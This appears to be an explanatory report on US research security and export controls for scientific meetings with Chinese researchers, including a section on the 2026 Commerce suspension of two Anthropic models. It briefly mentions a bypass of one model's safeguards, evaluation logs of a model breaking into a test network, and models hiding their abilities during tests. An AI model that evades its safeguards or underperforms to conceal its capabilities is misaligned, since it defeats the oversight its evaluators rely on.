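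Two earlier NIST decisions show the same kind of reasoning. In fiscal 2022, NIST refused a Chinese institute's request for help calibrating a scientific tool because the United States was ahead in that area and the tool had potential military uses. In February 2020, however, NIST let an employee visit China's National Institute of Metrology and accept flights and lodging from it, because the trip would help NIST compare its calibration services with China's. The Chinese side stood to gain more from the 2022 request, and NIST stood to learn more from the visit.

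The main addition in 2025 was the Research Security Risk Determination Matrix, which sorts warning signs by level of risk. Its chapter includes sample cases rated high and medium and a chart of technology readiness levels, which measure how close a technology is to practical use. According to Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), a local news site in Colorado, the matrix's high-risk indicators include "substantial malign foreign publications" and research or affiliations with universities or military bodies in countries of concern. Those countries are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela and Syria.

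### A worked case

Suppose Lin, the Beijing statistician from the Energy Department example, applies to spend a year at NIST developing statistical methods for testing AI models. The team would consider her answers roughly as follows.

| Question | Lin's answer | How it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliations | Works at a state institute; took her first degree at a Chinese university with military links | High-risk indicator in the matrix, though Strouse and colleagues treat an old undergraduate tie as weaker than a current one |
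| Funding | Her institute pays her salary | Warning sign, because the money comes from a country of concern |
| Recruitment | Answered an open advertisement | Favourable; an unsolicited approach would raise suspicion |
| Technology | AI | Warning sign, because China's government seeks it |
| Military use within five years | Possible, since armed forces also need to test AI models | Warning sign |
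| Results | All for publication | Favourable, because it supports treating the work as fundamental research |
| Access | One office and one public dataset, in working hours | Limits what she could take |
| Benefit to NIST | Brings a method that nobody at NIST has mastered | The gain to weigh against the risks |

Lin's university tie alone would give her a high-risk indicator. Read literally, the matrix would give one to almost every scientist who trained in China, so the indicator would not help the team tell them apart. The team would have to consider whether the tie is current, what she has published recently and with whom, and what she would see at NIST.

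A high rating does not necessarily mean refusal. NIST took precautions in all ten of the earlier medium-to-high cases and did not count them among its refusals. NIST would probably admit Lin with conditions. The team could brief her host on threats, inspect the workspace for security gaps, make sure colleagues know what she may access, and require a progress report partway through. If she needed controlled information, NIST would also need an approved technology control plan.

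Changing one answer could change the result. Strouse and colleagues advise against accepting anyone with a grant from the Chinese Scholarship Council. They also rate a tie to a malign talent programme as a very high risk that will probably outweigh any benefit. Foreign governments use these programmes to acquire technology or unpublished research improperly. Lin could not lead the project, because Strouse and colleagues do not allow an associate to be its principal investigator.

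The weak point is the reliance on the host, who supplies most of the answers, including those on military uses and the benefit to NIST, and usually wants the guest to come. The specialists on the team can challenge those answers, but benefit and risk can't be measured in the same unit, so two careful teams could reach different decisions about Lin.

### The dispute of 2026

In January 2026, researchers at NIST began to hear that the agency would limit how long foreigners could stay. Several researchers told Physics Today that James Kushmerick, director of NIST's Physical Measurement Laboratory, confirmed the policy at a staff meeting on 4 February (*NIST to introduce restrictions on non-US citizens*, 2026).

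Boulder Reporting Lab first reported the changes on 12 February. Its sources said that foreign graduate students and postdoctoral researchers would get two-year agreements with a possible third year, and that the acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to approve every agreement personally. Laboratory leaders would have to show that no qualified American was available before taking on a foreign researcher. Reviews of people from "high risk" countries, including China, Russia, Venezuela and Iran, would be done by 31 March, followed by people from "medium risk" countries by 30 September and everyone else by 31 December.

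A government official estimated that NIST had about 500 foreign guest researchers, at least half of them probably students or postdocs. A science doctorate often takes five years or more, so one NIST source said the rules "basically" banned foreign graduate students. Physics Today reported that the time limit would also count years researchers had already spent there.

On 17 February, NIST said that it was developing new criteria for its foreign associates but had not finalised them. It added that the programme was meant for short-term collaborations. Scientists told Boulder Reporting Lab that the changes were already in effect and that some people had been told to look for other laboratories. Almost all of these scientists spoke anonymously, and staff had received nothing in writing. Since NIST had confirmed that it was preparing a policy, the disagreement was over whether managers had started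 to apply it.

Two Democrats on the House science committee, Zoe Lofgren and April McClain Delaney, wrote to Burkhardt on 19 February. They argued that the limit would stop foreign students from completing doctorates at NIST and cut the country off from their research, according to Boulder Reporting Lab's *Representatives press NIST for answers on limits to international researchers* (2026). They asked for a briefing by 25 February but had received no reply by then. A NIST physicist told Physics Today that senior managers had informed scientists on 24 February that the decisions were not final.

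At a Senate confirmation hearing on 5 March, Senator John Hickenlooper asked Arvind Raman, the nominee for NIST director, about reports that NIST had tried to expel more than 500 foreign researchers. Raman replied that he had seen only press reports and knew of no such policy.

Burkhardt emailed NIST researchers the next day. "There is no explicit ban on foreign national research associates from any country," he wrote, and no mandatory limit on how long they could stay. He also wrote that NIST was reviewing its security protocols. By 12 March, managers had stopped shortening agreements but had not restored those they had already cut, Boulder Reporting Lab reported. Some foreign researchers were leaving anyway.

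### The rule in December 2026

As of early December, there was no sign that NIST had published the new criteria or withdrawn Burkhardt's email. NIST therefore has no announced ban by nationality, except for citizens of state sponsors of terrorism, and no fixed limit on a guest's total stay. The Commerce Department's 2021 access rules and NIST's yearly reviews still apply.

The email gives foreign researchers less assurance than it might seem to. Burkhardt denied an "explicit" ban and a "mandated" limit, so managers can still refuse an individual or offer a short agreement. His review of the protocols could also lead to new restrictions.

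Immigration law separately limits how long some foreign researchers can stay. From 15 September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security was to admit holders of student and exchange visas for no more than four years at a time (Physics Today, *FYI science policy news*, 2026). Labour and education organisations sued in August to stop the change (AIP, *The Week of August 24, 2026*, 2026). The limit matters for a doctoral student at NIST, but not for a scientist visiting for three days.

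### What applies to a short meeting

The argument over time limits concerned people who work at NIST for months or years. A Chinese evaluator at a three-day workshop would not be an associate and would not go through the yearly reviews. But the Commerce Department's rules also cover short visits, and CITADEL could presumably screen the evaluator, since it covers foreign nationals entering federal facilities.

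Strouse and colleagues recommend yearly training for staff who escort foreign visitors, even on day visits. They describe reviews for associates, foreign travel, collaborations, products and services, and research funding, but none specifically for short campus visits. If the workshop led to joint research, the team would review the collaboration at the start and again before publication.

If NIST staff went abroad or joined a video call, the team would review their participation. Staff would have to give the purpose of the event, the host, the title and abstract of any talk, and who was paying.

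| | Lin as a guest for a year | Lin at a three-day workshop at NIST | NIST staff meeting Lin abroad or by video |
|---|---|---|---|
| What NIST examines | Her ties, funding, project and access | Her access to the site | The event, the talk and its audience |
| Risk matrix | Yes | Not as an associate | Not as an associate |
| Background check | Yes | Access screening | None by NIST |
| Repeat review | At least yearly | Only if joint research follows | For each event |
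| Precautions | Trained host, limited access | Trained escort | Secured laptop and checklist for a video call |

A meeting between CAISI and Chinese evaluators would match several warning signs in the guide for travel and video calls. It would be a private event with an organisation from a country of concern, on a technology that China wants, and the Americans might discuss unpublished findings. These signs are reasons for closer review but do not rule the meeting out.

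NIST had handled few such cases when GAO examined its records. Between August 2021 and April 2023, the team considered 11 requests for virtual meetings involving countries of concern and rejected two. GAO counted only one request for in-person travel involving a country of concern among about 5,300 travel requests since March 2017, and NIST approved it.

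## When does a conversation count as an export?

Access rules at the Energy Department's laboratories and NIST determine who may attend a meeting, while export law limits what the Americans may tell or show the visitors. For most civilian science, the relevant rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They cover commercial goods, software and know-how, including items with military uses. Under these rules, a scientist in California can export know-how to China just by talking.

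Releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is an export, known as a deemed export, according to the regulations on the BIS website. This part of the definition does not cover object code, the compiled form of a program that a computer runs. Running a compiled program in front of a visitor is therefore not a deemed export of the program, but showing her its source code can be.

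### Technology, release and foreign person

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, defines technology to include information needed to develop, produce or use a product, software or another technology. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the information need not exist in physical form. An experienced engineer's unwritten knowledge of how to make a part can therefore be technology.

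According to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, a release can happen when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes the information on in speech or writing. Giving a visitor a password that opens controlled files needs the same authorisation as giving her the files.

A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's Executive Power Blog. The University of Washington's *Deemed Export Rule* adds that the rule exempts people with protected immigration status, such as refugees.

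A release that is a deemed export counts as an export to the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The Energy Department's access order and the State Department's rules on defence articles (weapons and related equipment) treat nationality differently. The defence rules count every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residence, according to the text at CustomsMobile.

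| Person at a meeting in the US | Energy Department access order | Export Administration Regulations | Defence-article rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, a Chinese citizen | National of a country of risk | Export to China | Export to China |
| Chinese-born scientist, now a Canadian citizen | National of a country of risk | Export to Canada | Export to Canada and China |
| Chinese citizen with a US green card | National of a country of risk | No export | No export |
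| Chinese-born scientist, now a US citizen | Not covered | No export | No export |

A host can usually apply the Commerce test by checking a visitor's passport and residence permit. Unlike the Energy Department's order, the test does not depend on the visitor's employer, so an Italian who works for a university in Beijing counts as Italian. If the American host knows that he will take the information back to his university, she probably needs to consider the rules for China as well.

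### When a release needs a licence

Much ordinary technical information can go to a Chinese citizen without a licence. An American who wants to tell Lin something could work through these questions:

1. Is the information published, or does it come from fundamental research? If so, the regulations generally do not apply.
2. Does the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled items, include the information, and does the entry require a licence for China?
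3. Is Lin's institute on the Entity List? Exports to the organisations on this list can need a licence even if the item is not in the catalogue.
4. Does the American know that the information will serve a weapons programme or a foreign military intelligence service?
5. Has BIS told the American's employer, by letter, that it needs a licence?

If the answer to any of questions 2 to 5 is yes, the American must not release the information until BIS grants a licence, unless a licence exception applies. Laboratories that hold such information usually use a technology control plan to keep it from visitors. Even an unintentional violation can bring a civil penalty, and a wilful one can bring up to 20 years in prison.

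### What the exclusions cover

Information is published if the public can get it without restriction, for example from a journal, an open website or a library. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) also treats a manuscript as published before it appears if the author sends it to a journal's editors or reviewers, foreign co-authors, researchers doing fundamental research or the organisers of an open conference. The author must intend to make the material public if it is accepted. Some encryption software remains controlled even after publication.

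Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Technology that arises from it is outside the Commerce regulations if the researchers intend to publish it. A journal does not have to accept the paper, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The licence requirements of the Entity List also do not apply to work that stays within fundamental research, so a host could do such work with a listed institute.

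The exclusion covers the results of research but not the controlled technology used in it, as a note in BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* makes clear. If a company lends a laboratory a controlled design for an experiment, the laboratory can publish its findings but may still need a licence to show Lin the design. A laboratory also loses the exclusion for results it decides to keep proprietary.

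The State Department's rules have a similar but narrower exclusion. University research loses the exclusion if the university accepts other restrictions on publication, or if the US government funds the work and attaches access and dissemination controls, according to Berkeley Lab's *Fundamental research exclusion exemption*.

A test based on researchers' intent gives them latitude but is hard for others to check. A dated publication plan would help a host show that she already intended to publish when she spoke to Lin.

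### The same detail, told, shown and published

According to New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, giving infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in the United States, for example, may count as sending it to China. Suppose a manufacturer has told a laboratory how slowly to cool the crystal in an infrared detector so that it does not crack, and that this cooling schedule is on the Commerce Control List and needs a licence for China.

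If an American tells Lin the schedule over lunch, that counts as a release. He needs a licence even if she didn't ask about it and takes no notes.

On a tour, Lin walks past the furnace. The closed steel box reveals nothing about the cooling schedule, so seeing it is not a release. But if Lin can read the schedule on the control screen, the visual inspection reveals the technology, and the laboratory needs the same licence as for the lunch conversation. The staff can avoid this by switching off the screen before she arrives.

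If the manufacturer then publishes the schedule in an open journal, the regulations no longer apply to it. The American may email Lin the paper and explain the cooling curve step by step. But the exclusion covers only what the manufacturer published. If Lin asks why the crystal cannot cool faster, a full answer might describe failed trials that the paper left out, and those details could still be controlled technology.

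The result can look strange, because the American needs a licence to tell one Chinese scientist something that the manufacturer may tell the whole world. The rule makes more sense if export control is meant to preserve a technical lead, since keeping one scientist from reading a published paper would not preserve that lead. Export control offers much less protection if the information itself is dangerous, because published methods are excluded however dangerous they are, and publication makes them available to everyone.

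The origin of the schedule also matters. If the laboratory's own scientists had discovered it in fundamental research they intended to publish, they could have told Lin about it before the paper appeared. But the schedule came from the manufacturer, so the scientists would need the manufacturer's permission to publish it.

### Meetings abroad, nuclear technology and weapons

Telling Lin about the cooling schedule while she is in Beijing, by video call or in person, is an ordinary export to China. Taking the schedule into Switzerland is an export to that country, even if it stays on a laptop that nobody opens. Telling Lin about it in Geneva is a deemed reexport to China. BIS rules define a deemed reexport as a release outside the United States to a citizen or permanent resident of another country. Meeting at a hotel in Geneva avoids the Energy Department's access order, but the export question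 remains much the same.

The Energy Department has its own export rule for nuclear technology, 10 CFR Part 810. It covers technology and assistance for activities such as designing reactors and enriching uranium. It can apply to conversations with foreign nationals inside the United States. Sharing covered technology with China generally requires specific authorisation from the Energy Secretary. The rule exempts public information and the results of fundamental research.

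The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover defence articles and related technical data. Performing a defence service for a foreign person also counts as an export, whether in the United States or abroad. US policy is to refuse licences under these rules for China, so organisers of an unclassified meeting should keep anything the rules cover off the agenda.

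### Are AI model weights controlled?

Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds to an input. In January 2025, BIS created a control on the weights of the most advanced models, entry 4E091 on the Commerce Control List, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that BIS believed no existing model had reached, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025).

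The entry exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best model with published weights. It required a licence worldwide for other models, and BIS would presume denial for countries outside a short list of allies. The rule also covered weights that developers abroad had trained on certain American chips.

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations. A year later, GAO concluded that the announcement was a rule that BIS should have sent to Congress, according to Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models*. So the control was in the regulations for about 18 months, and BIS could have started enforcing it without writing a new rule.

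BIS ended this arrangement with an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that the rule formally rescinds the regulations that implemented the AI Diffusion Rule, which would end the control on weights.

The law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) is less explicit. It reports that BIS removed the worldwide regional-stability licensing system and the limits for groups of countries, but it does not mention 4E091. The licence requirement for weights was in the regional-stability section, so 4E091 probably no longer requires a licence even if it is still on the list. A laboratory that plans to hand over weights should still check the current list.

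As of early December 2026, the United States therefore probably has no export control written specifically for model weights. BIS can still require a licence because of the recipient or the intended use, restrict a particular model by letter, or attach conditions to chip sales. For example, under a January 2026 rule that allowed case-by-case sales of some Nvidia-class chips to China, cloud companies receiving the chips had to commit not to transfer weights trained on them.

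### Hacking tools, pathogens and chemicals

An evaluator who tests whether an AI model can help with hacking or making weapons may have information that the Commerce Control List covers, whether or not the list covers the model itself.

Since 2022, the list has covered technology for developing intrusion software and certain software for creating, delivering or controlling it. Intrusion software defeats a device's protections to extract data or change how a program runs. BIS left out vulnerability disclosure (sharing a flaw with the people responsible for fixing it) and the exchange of information needed to respond to an attack. A licence exception allows many other transfers, but it generally excludes government users in China.

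Suppose an American evaluator has found an unpublished way to turn a software flaw into a working attack. The exemption would cover explaining the flaw to the software's maker in Shanghai so that it can issue a fix, but telling Lin, who works for a state institute, how to build the attack could require a licence.

For biology and chemistry, the list includes technology for developing or producing listed pathogens and toxins, and technology for plants that make listed chemicals. An American also needs a licence to export any item subject to the regulations, even an unlisted one, if she knows the recipient will use it for chemical or biological weapons. The State Department's rules apply to agents developed specifically for war.

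An export officer's approval does not show that a conversation is safe, because none of these rules is a general test of danger. A harmful method that someone has published may be free of export controls, while a minor unpublished detail about producing a listed toxin may require a licence. A scientist who combines published facts into a working procedure may have created new, unpublished technology, and a lawyer would have to decide whether the control list covers it.

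### What changed in November 2026

The November rule mainly concerns chips used to train and run AI models. Chinese companies had been renting time on advanced chips in other countries because they could not buy them. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre abroad that gives organisations based in China, or in other countries on BIS's arms-embargo list, access to computing power above a set threshold.

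National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the threshold at 758 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-based companies that report their shipments. The rule's text does not cover computing rented from data centres in the United States.

This changes little for a meeting about testing methods. The rule covers software and technology associated with the chips, so an American could not freely explain controlled chip designs, but earlier rules already covered those. A joint experiment would be more of a problem if it gave a Chinese institute access to a very large computing cluster abroad, though a small demonstration would be far below the threshold.

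The rule also departs from BIS's earlier view of its authority. The agency had previously advised that the regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the law allows BIS to impose every part of the rule, since Congress has not passed a bill that would give it power over remote access.

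In its announcement, BIS attributed the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. In the same month, the Treasury Secretary said that the two governments expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models. The two policies can be compatible because sharing a test method does not give the other side computing power, but the offer of an exchange is not a general relaxation of export controls.

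### The suspension of Mythos and Fable 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to stop foreigners from using two AI models from the American company Anthropic. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards that restricted hacking and some other uses. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic gave it to fewer customers, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

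On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), the letter applied to every destination and every foreign person "wherever located," and expressly included deemed exports. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

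The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this kind of diversion, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

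In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government issued the directive because it knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known, and said that other public models could find them too. Because the company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

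Mayer Brown explains that the letter went further than BIS's previous practice in two ways. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had also said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. The letter treated letting Lin type questions into a model on an American server as an export of the model, which it would not have been under the older view.

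The letter's reach was also hard to reconcile with its legal basis. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries and uses, but the licence requirement applied equally to a Canadian accountant and a Chinese officer. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Anthropic might also have argued that the software was already widely available and therefore published.

The Commerce Department relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 the next day, but Mondaq reported later in July that Mythos was still limited to approved US institutions.

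Lutnick based the withdrawal on BIS's assessment of the risk of diversion at the time, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. An unnamed source in The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* said the company had also added a safeguard against attempts to bypass Fable 5's protections. The public evidence does not show which of these steps persuaded the government.

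The withdrawal left the legal dispute unsettled. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. Members of the House asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

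Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The department can do this by private letter, with immediate effect, so the organisers of a meeting could agree to demonstrate a model and find on the day that their Chinese guests need a licence to use it.

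## How are sensitive subjects kept out of an unclassified meeting?

Export law covers particular technologies, but an Energy Department laboratory must review a wider range of subjects before a foreign visitor may hear about them. For each meeting, staff identify nearby work on those subjects, secure material the visitors are not allowed to have, and check beforehand what the Americans plan to show and say.

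### What counts as sensitive

Under Order 142.3C, an unclassified subject is sensitive if it belongs to any of these groups:

- subjects under federal export controls
- research areas that the Risk Matrix marks as restricted
- three kinds of controlled unclassified information, which concern critical energy infrastructure, the protection of nuclear facilities and materials, and vulnerabilities in information systems

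The Department of Energy wrote the matrix to protect economic and intellectual competitiveness, so it can include subjects that have no use in weapons. The Under Secretary for Science maintains the definition of sensitive subjects, and a working group reviews it every year. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that the definition can change, so an organiser who reuses last year's agenda needs to check it against the current definition.

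The vulnerability category comes from the government's register of controlled unclassified information. The National Archives' entry, *Information Systems Vulnerability Information*, describes it as information that could lead to harm to information systems if not protected.

That description is broad enough to matter to anyone who discusses what AI models can do to computer systems. Suppose an evaluator at a US government body reports that a model broke into a test network in 14 of 40 attempts. The score would not help a visitor attack anything, but the log of a successful attempt might show a flaw in widely used software that the maker has not yet fixed, and would then probably belong in the category. An evaluator could bring vulnerability information into a talk about test methods by choosing a vivid example.

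The Energy Department's definition does not bind CAISI, but the register covers the whole executive branch, so CAISI's staff would also have to protect vulnerability information that the government holds. A flaw that a private researcher found without government involvement would normally fall outside the category.

Other parts of AI research could become sensitive. In August 2026, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) included a new list of critical and emerging technologies, which agencies use when they write export rules and vet research proposals. Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* reported that the new list drops "AI assurance and assessment techniques." It adds AI security, AI-enabled autonomous cyber capabilities, and interpretability and control (understanding how models work and keeping their behaviour within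 limits). The list does not by itself make a subject sensitive, but if the Energy Department revises its matrix to match, a talk on scoring tests could be easier to approve than one on controlling a model.

### Sorting the topics

Organisers can sort most topics before they write an agenda. Berkeley Lab's *Export Compliance Fundamental Research Decision Tree* (2020) takes staff through questions like these:

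- Have the researchers published the technology, or do they intend to publish it without restriction?
- Does the money come from a military or intelligence agency, or from a defence contractor?
- Does the work involve proprietary data, unpublished inventions, closed source code or a nondisclosure agreement?

If the answers point to a restriction, staff have to contact the export control office.

A confidential meeting could need more export review than an open one. Two delegations might want to sign a nondisclosure agreement so that they can speak more freely, but Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies* warns that signing such an agreement about research, or letting a sponsor decide which results to publish, makes the research subject to export control.

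### Inside a technology control plan

Berkeley Lab's *Above EAR99* says the lab usually requires a technology control plan before staff receive technical data that is on the Commerce Control List. *Technology Control Plan*, a set of training slides from the nuclear weapons agency NNSA, quotes Commerce Department guidance that informal technical exchanges with foreign visitors, employees and customers pose some of the greatest risks of accidental export violations.

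According to the U.S. Army's *Technology Control Plan*, defence contractors must write such plans when they hire foreign nationals or host them for long visits. This may explain why a typical plan covers rooms and computers in much more detail than conversation.

Texas A&M University's *Technology Control Plan* is a template for controlling civilian technology that also has military uses. The outline below follows its 15 sections. The examples assume that the laboratory holds the detector manufacturer's cooling schedule, which needs a licence for China, and that Lin is coming for a workshop.

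1. Reason for the plan: the export rules that apply and the penalties for breaking them.
2. Description of the research: what the laboratory does with the technology, and whether any work happens elsewhere or with outside partners.
3. Roles: a responsible individual decides who takes part. An export administrator classifies the technology, a facilities manager looks after the doors, and an IT manager looks after accounts.
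4. Rooms: each laboratory or office covered, and who has keys. The furnace room would be listed here.
5. Items: a description of each item, its number on the control list, the reason for control and its serial number. The schedule and any software containing it belong here.
6. Authorised people: US citizens and permanent residents, plus foreign nationals who need no licence or already have one. Lin is not on the list.
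7. Storage and use: locked cabinets. In a shared laboratory, staff keep other people out while they use the technology, if necessary with a sign on the door.
8. Data files: passwords, marked files in a secured directory, and designated university laptops. Staff may not copy the data to USB drives, or photocopy documents without permission.
9. Transfers: nobody may send the data to an unauthorised person, describe its content to them or let them see a controlled item. This rule covers both a remark to Lin over lunch and a control screen left on during her tour.
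10. Travel: nobody may take a laptop holding the data out of the United States.
11. Departures: people who leave the project lose access immediately but must keep the information confidential.
12. Breaches: staff report suspected breaches as soon as they discover them.
13. Records: classification decisions, names of authorised people, signed forms and licences.
14. Training: a course on export controls and training on the plan itself, both before anyone gets access.
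15. Revisions: the four officials in section 3 must authorise any change, and each version has a number and a date.

The officials and every participant sign the plan, acknowledging that they could be personally liable for an unlawful release. An appendix lists each authorised person's citizenship and training date.

The template has no section on escorts because it bars unauthorised people from the room. At an Energy Department laboratory, the site's security plan sets out when visitors need an escort.

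The only rule on conversation is the ban in section 9 on describing the content to unauthorised people. The NIST template by Strouse and colleagues has more on this, including a part headed "Restricted Communications," in which staff explain how they will limit discussions of controlled technology to authorised people, in places where nobody else can hear. According to the University of Central Florida's *Research Security Measures*, plans there also set out what information staff may share or present and what will happen to the material when the project ends. Speakers would probably find the statement of what they may present more useful than a long list of prohibitions.

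A control plan protects the cooling schedule from Lin, but it does not determine what the workshop covers, so the organisers also need to check the content of the meeting.

### Agendas and slides

The access request at an Energy Department laboratory already contains much of the agenda. The order also requires laboratories to warn planners and hosts about information that "could lead into sensitive or export-controlled areas." Reviewers therefore need to consider the topics a discussion is likely to reach as well as the one it starts with.

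A narrow agenda makes it easier to keep sensitive subjects out. Almost any remark about AI would fit under an agenda item called "testing AI models." If the item is instead "estimating a model's success rate from a small number of trials, using published results," everyone in the room can tell when the discussion has left the subject.

Laboratories review documents before release. At Los Alamos, staff submit them through an electronic system that numbers documents for unrestricted public release differently from controlled ones (Scarlett, *Export Control Overview*, 2023). The laboratory has also designated some subject areas in advance as unclassified and exempt from export control. It treats unpublished technology outside these areas and fundamental research as export controlled, and foreign nationals need the export team's approval to access it.

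In 2017, a Los Alamos employee included data on how materials behave under extreme conditions in a publication about high explosives. The data came from a database marked as controlled, and some of it was nonpublic data belonging to the military. The employee published it without the required Defense Department approval, which was an export violation. The marking was on the database, and a reviewer who saw only a few numbers in a paper might not have known where they came from. Authors should give reviewers the source of each figure on their slides.

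Publishing slides before the meeting is the safest way to prepare them, because reviewers would then have to decide whether anyone in the world should be allowed to see them. That question matters most for vulnerability information.

Projects need these checks even when the government supports them. In 2000, Los Alamos violated export rules while working on a programme to make the United States safer by helping Russia secure its nuclear material. The laboratory sent equipment, including measuring devices, a computer and a printer, to Russian organisations barred from receiving it. It set up its formal export compliance programme as a result.

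### Rules for the room

The organisers also need a list of excluded topics, but giving it to the visitors would show them what the Americans want to protect. NIST's travel checklist tells staff to keep to the authorised topic. Organisers could similarly give both delegations a list of permitted topics and give the exclusions only to the Americans.

Someone in the room should have the authority to stop a discussion. Order 142.3C requires the host to understand the visitor's work but does not assign anyone to interrupt an American colleague. The host may be a poor choice, because hosts often speak at the meeting and want it to go well. A better choice would be another scientist who knows the subject well enough to see where an answer is heading. The laboratory should put this authority in writing, since a junior scientist may otherwise hesitate to interrupt a senior one.

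Before they leave, both delegations can agree on a short record of the topics they discussed, the documents they exchanged and the questions they postponed. FACTS does not show what people said, so this record would help the reviewers of the next meeting and make it harder for either side to claim later that the other had promised something. The record will probably leave out awkward moments, so the Americans still need a separate debriefing.

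### The unscripted answer

Reviewers can check slides before a meeting, but not the answers a speaker improvises. Suppose Lin asks why the Americans ran each test 200 times rather than 50. The reviewed answer is statistical, but the speaker remembers a better illustration, an unpublished test in which a model succeeded only once, on attempt 163, by using a flaw in a particular brand of router. Interrupting him after he has named the brand does little to protect the information.

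If the chair stops the discussion only when it approaches something sensitive, the visitors learn which subjects are sensitive. The chair could sometimes postpone harmless questions too, so that the visitors learn less from a postponement.

Organizers could ask for written questions a week ahead so that reviewers can check the answers. Speakers could also answer difficult questions later by sending a published paper. Either approach makes the meeting less useful, because scientists often learn most from follow-up questions. If every answer on a topic needs review, the delegations might as well exchange documents instead of discussing it.

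### The revealing question

The American scientists can also disclose information by asking questions. If one of them asks whether Chinese evaluators have seen a model hide its abilities during a particular kind of test, Lin may infer that the Americans have seen it or are worried about it. An ordinary review of slides would miss this, so reviewers should also see the main questions the Americans plan to ask.

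Counterintelligence officers should only remove questions, not add them. If they wrote the questions, the scientists would be collecting intelligence for the officers, which Energy Department guidance does not allow.

The visitors' questions can be informative too. In its checklist, NIST asks travellers to report any attempt, before, during or after the trip, to obtain information beyond the authorised scope.

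### The widening agenda

An agenda can also widen over several meetings. Suppose the first workshop covers statistical methods, the second the design of test tasks, the third sample tasks, and the fourth logs of models attempting them. Each workshop goes only slightly further than the last, but the reviewers would probably have refused the logs if someone had proposed them at the start.

To catch this, reviewers should compare each agenda with the first one they approved, not just the most recent. Stony Brook University's *Technology Control Plans* tells staff to consult the research security office before they change the people, access or technology under a plan. The same rule would be useful for a series of meetings, especially at an Energy Department laboratory, where one approval can cover several workshops.

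Governments often begin with a safe subject in order to move on to a more useful one, so widening the agenda may be the whole purpose of the talks. That is a good reason to widen it, but officials should decide to do so openly, with a new review, rather than discover afterwards that it has happened.

### National Security Decision Directive 189

Some scientists object in principle to keeping unclassified research out of a meeting. They usually cite National Security Decision Directive 189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, which President Reagan signed on 21 September 1985.

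At the time, Soviet-bloc countries were trying to acquire American technology for their armed forces. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by former Cornell president Dale Corson, had found that a significant amount was reaching the Soviet Union, but that little of it came through universities or open communication about fundamental research.

Reagan's policy was to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." If national security required control of federally funded fundamental research, agencies were to classify it, and to decide whether to do so before awarding a grant or contract. If the research was not classified, they could not restrict how scientists carried it out or reported it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes."

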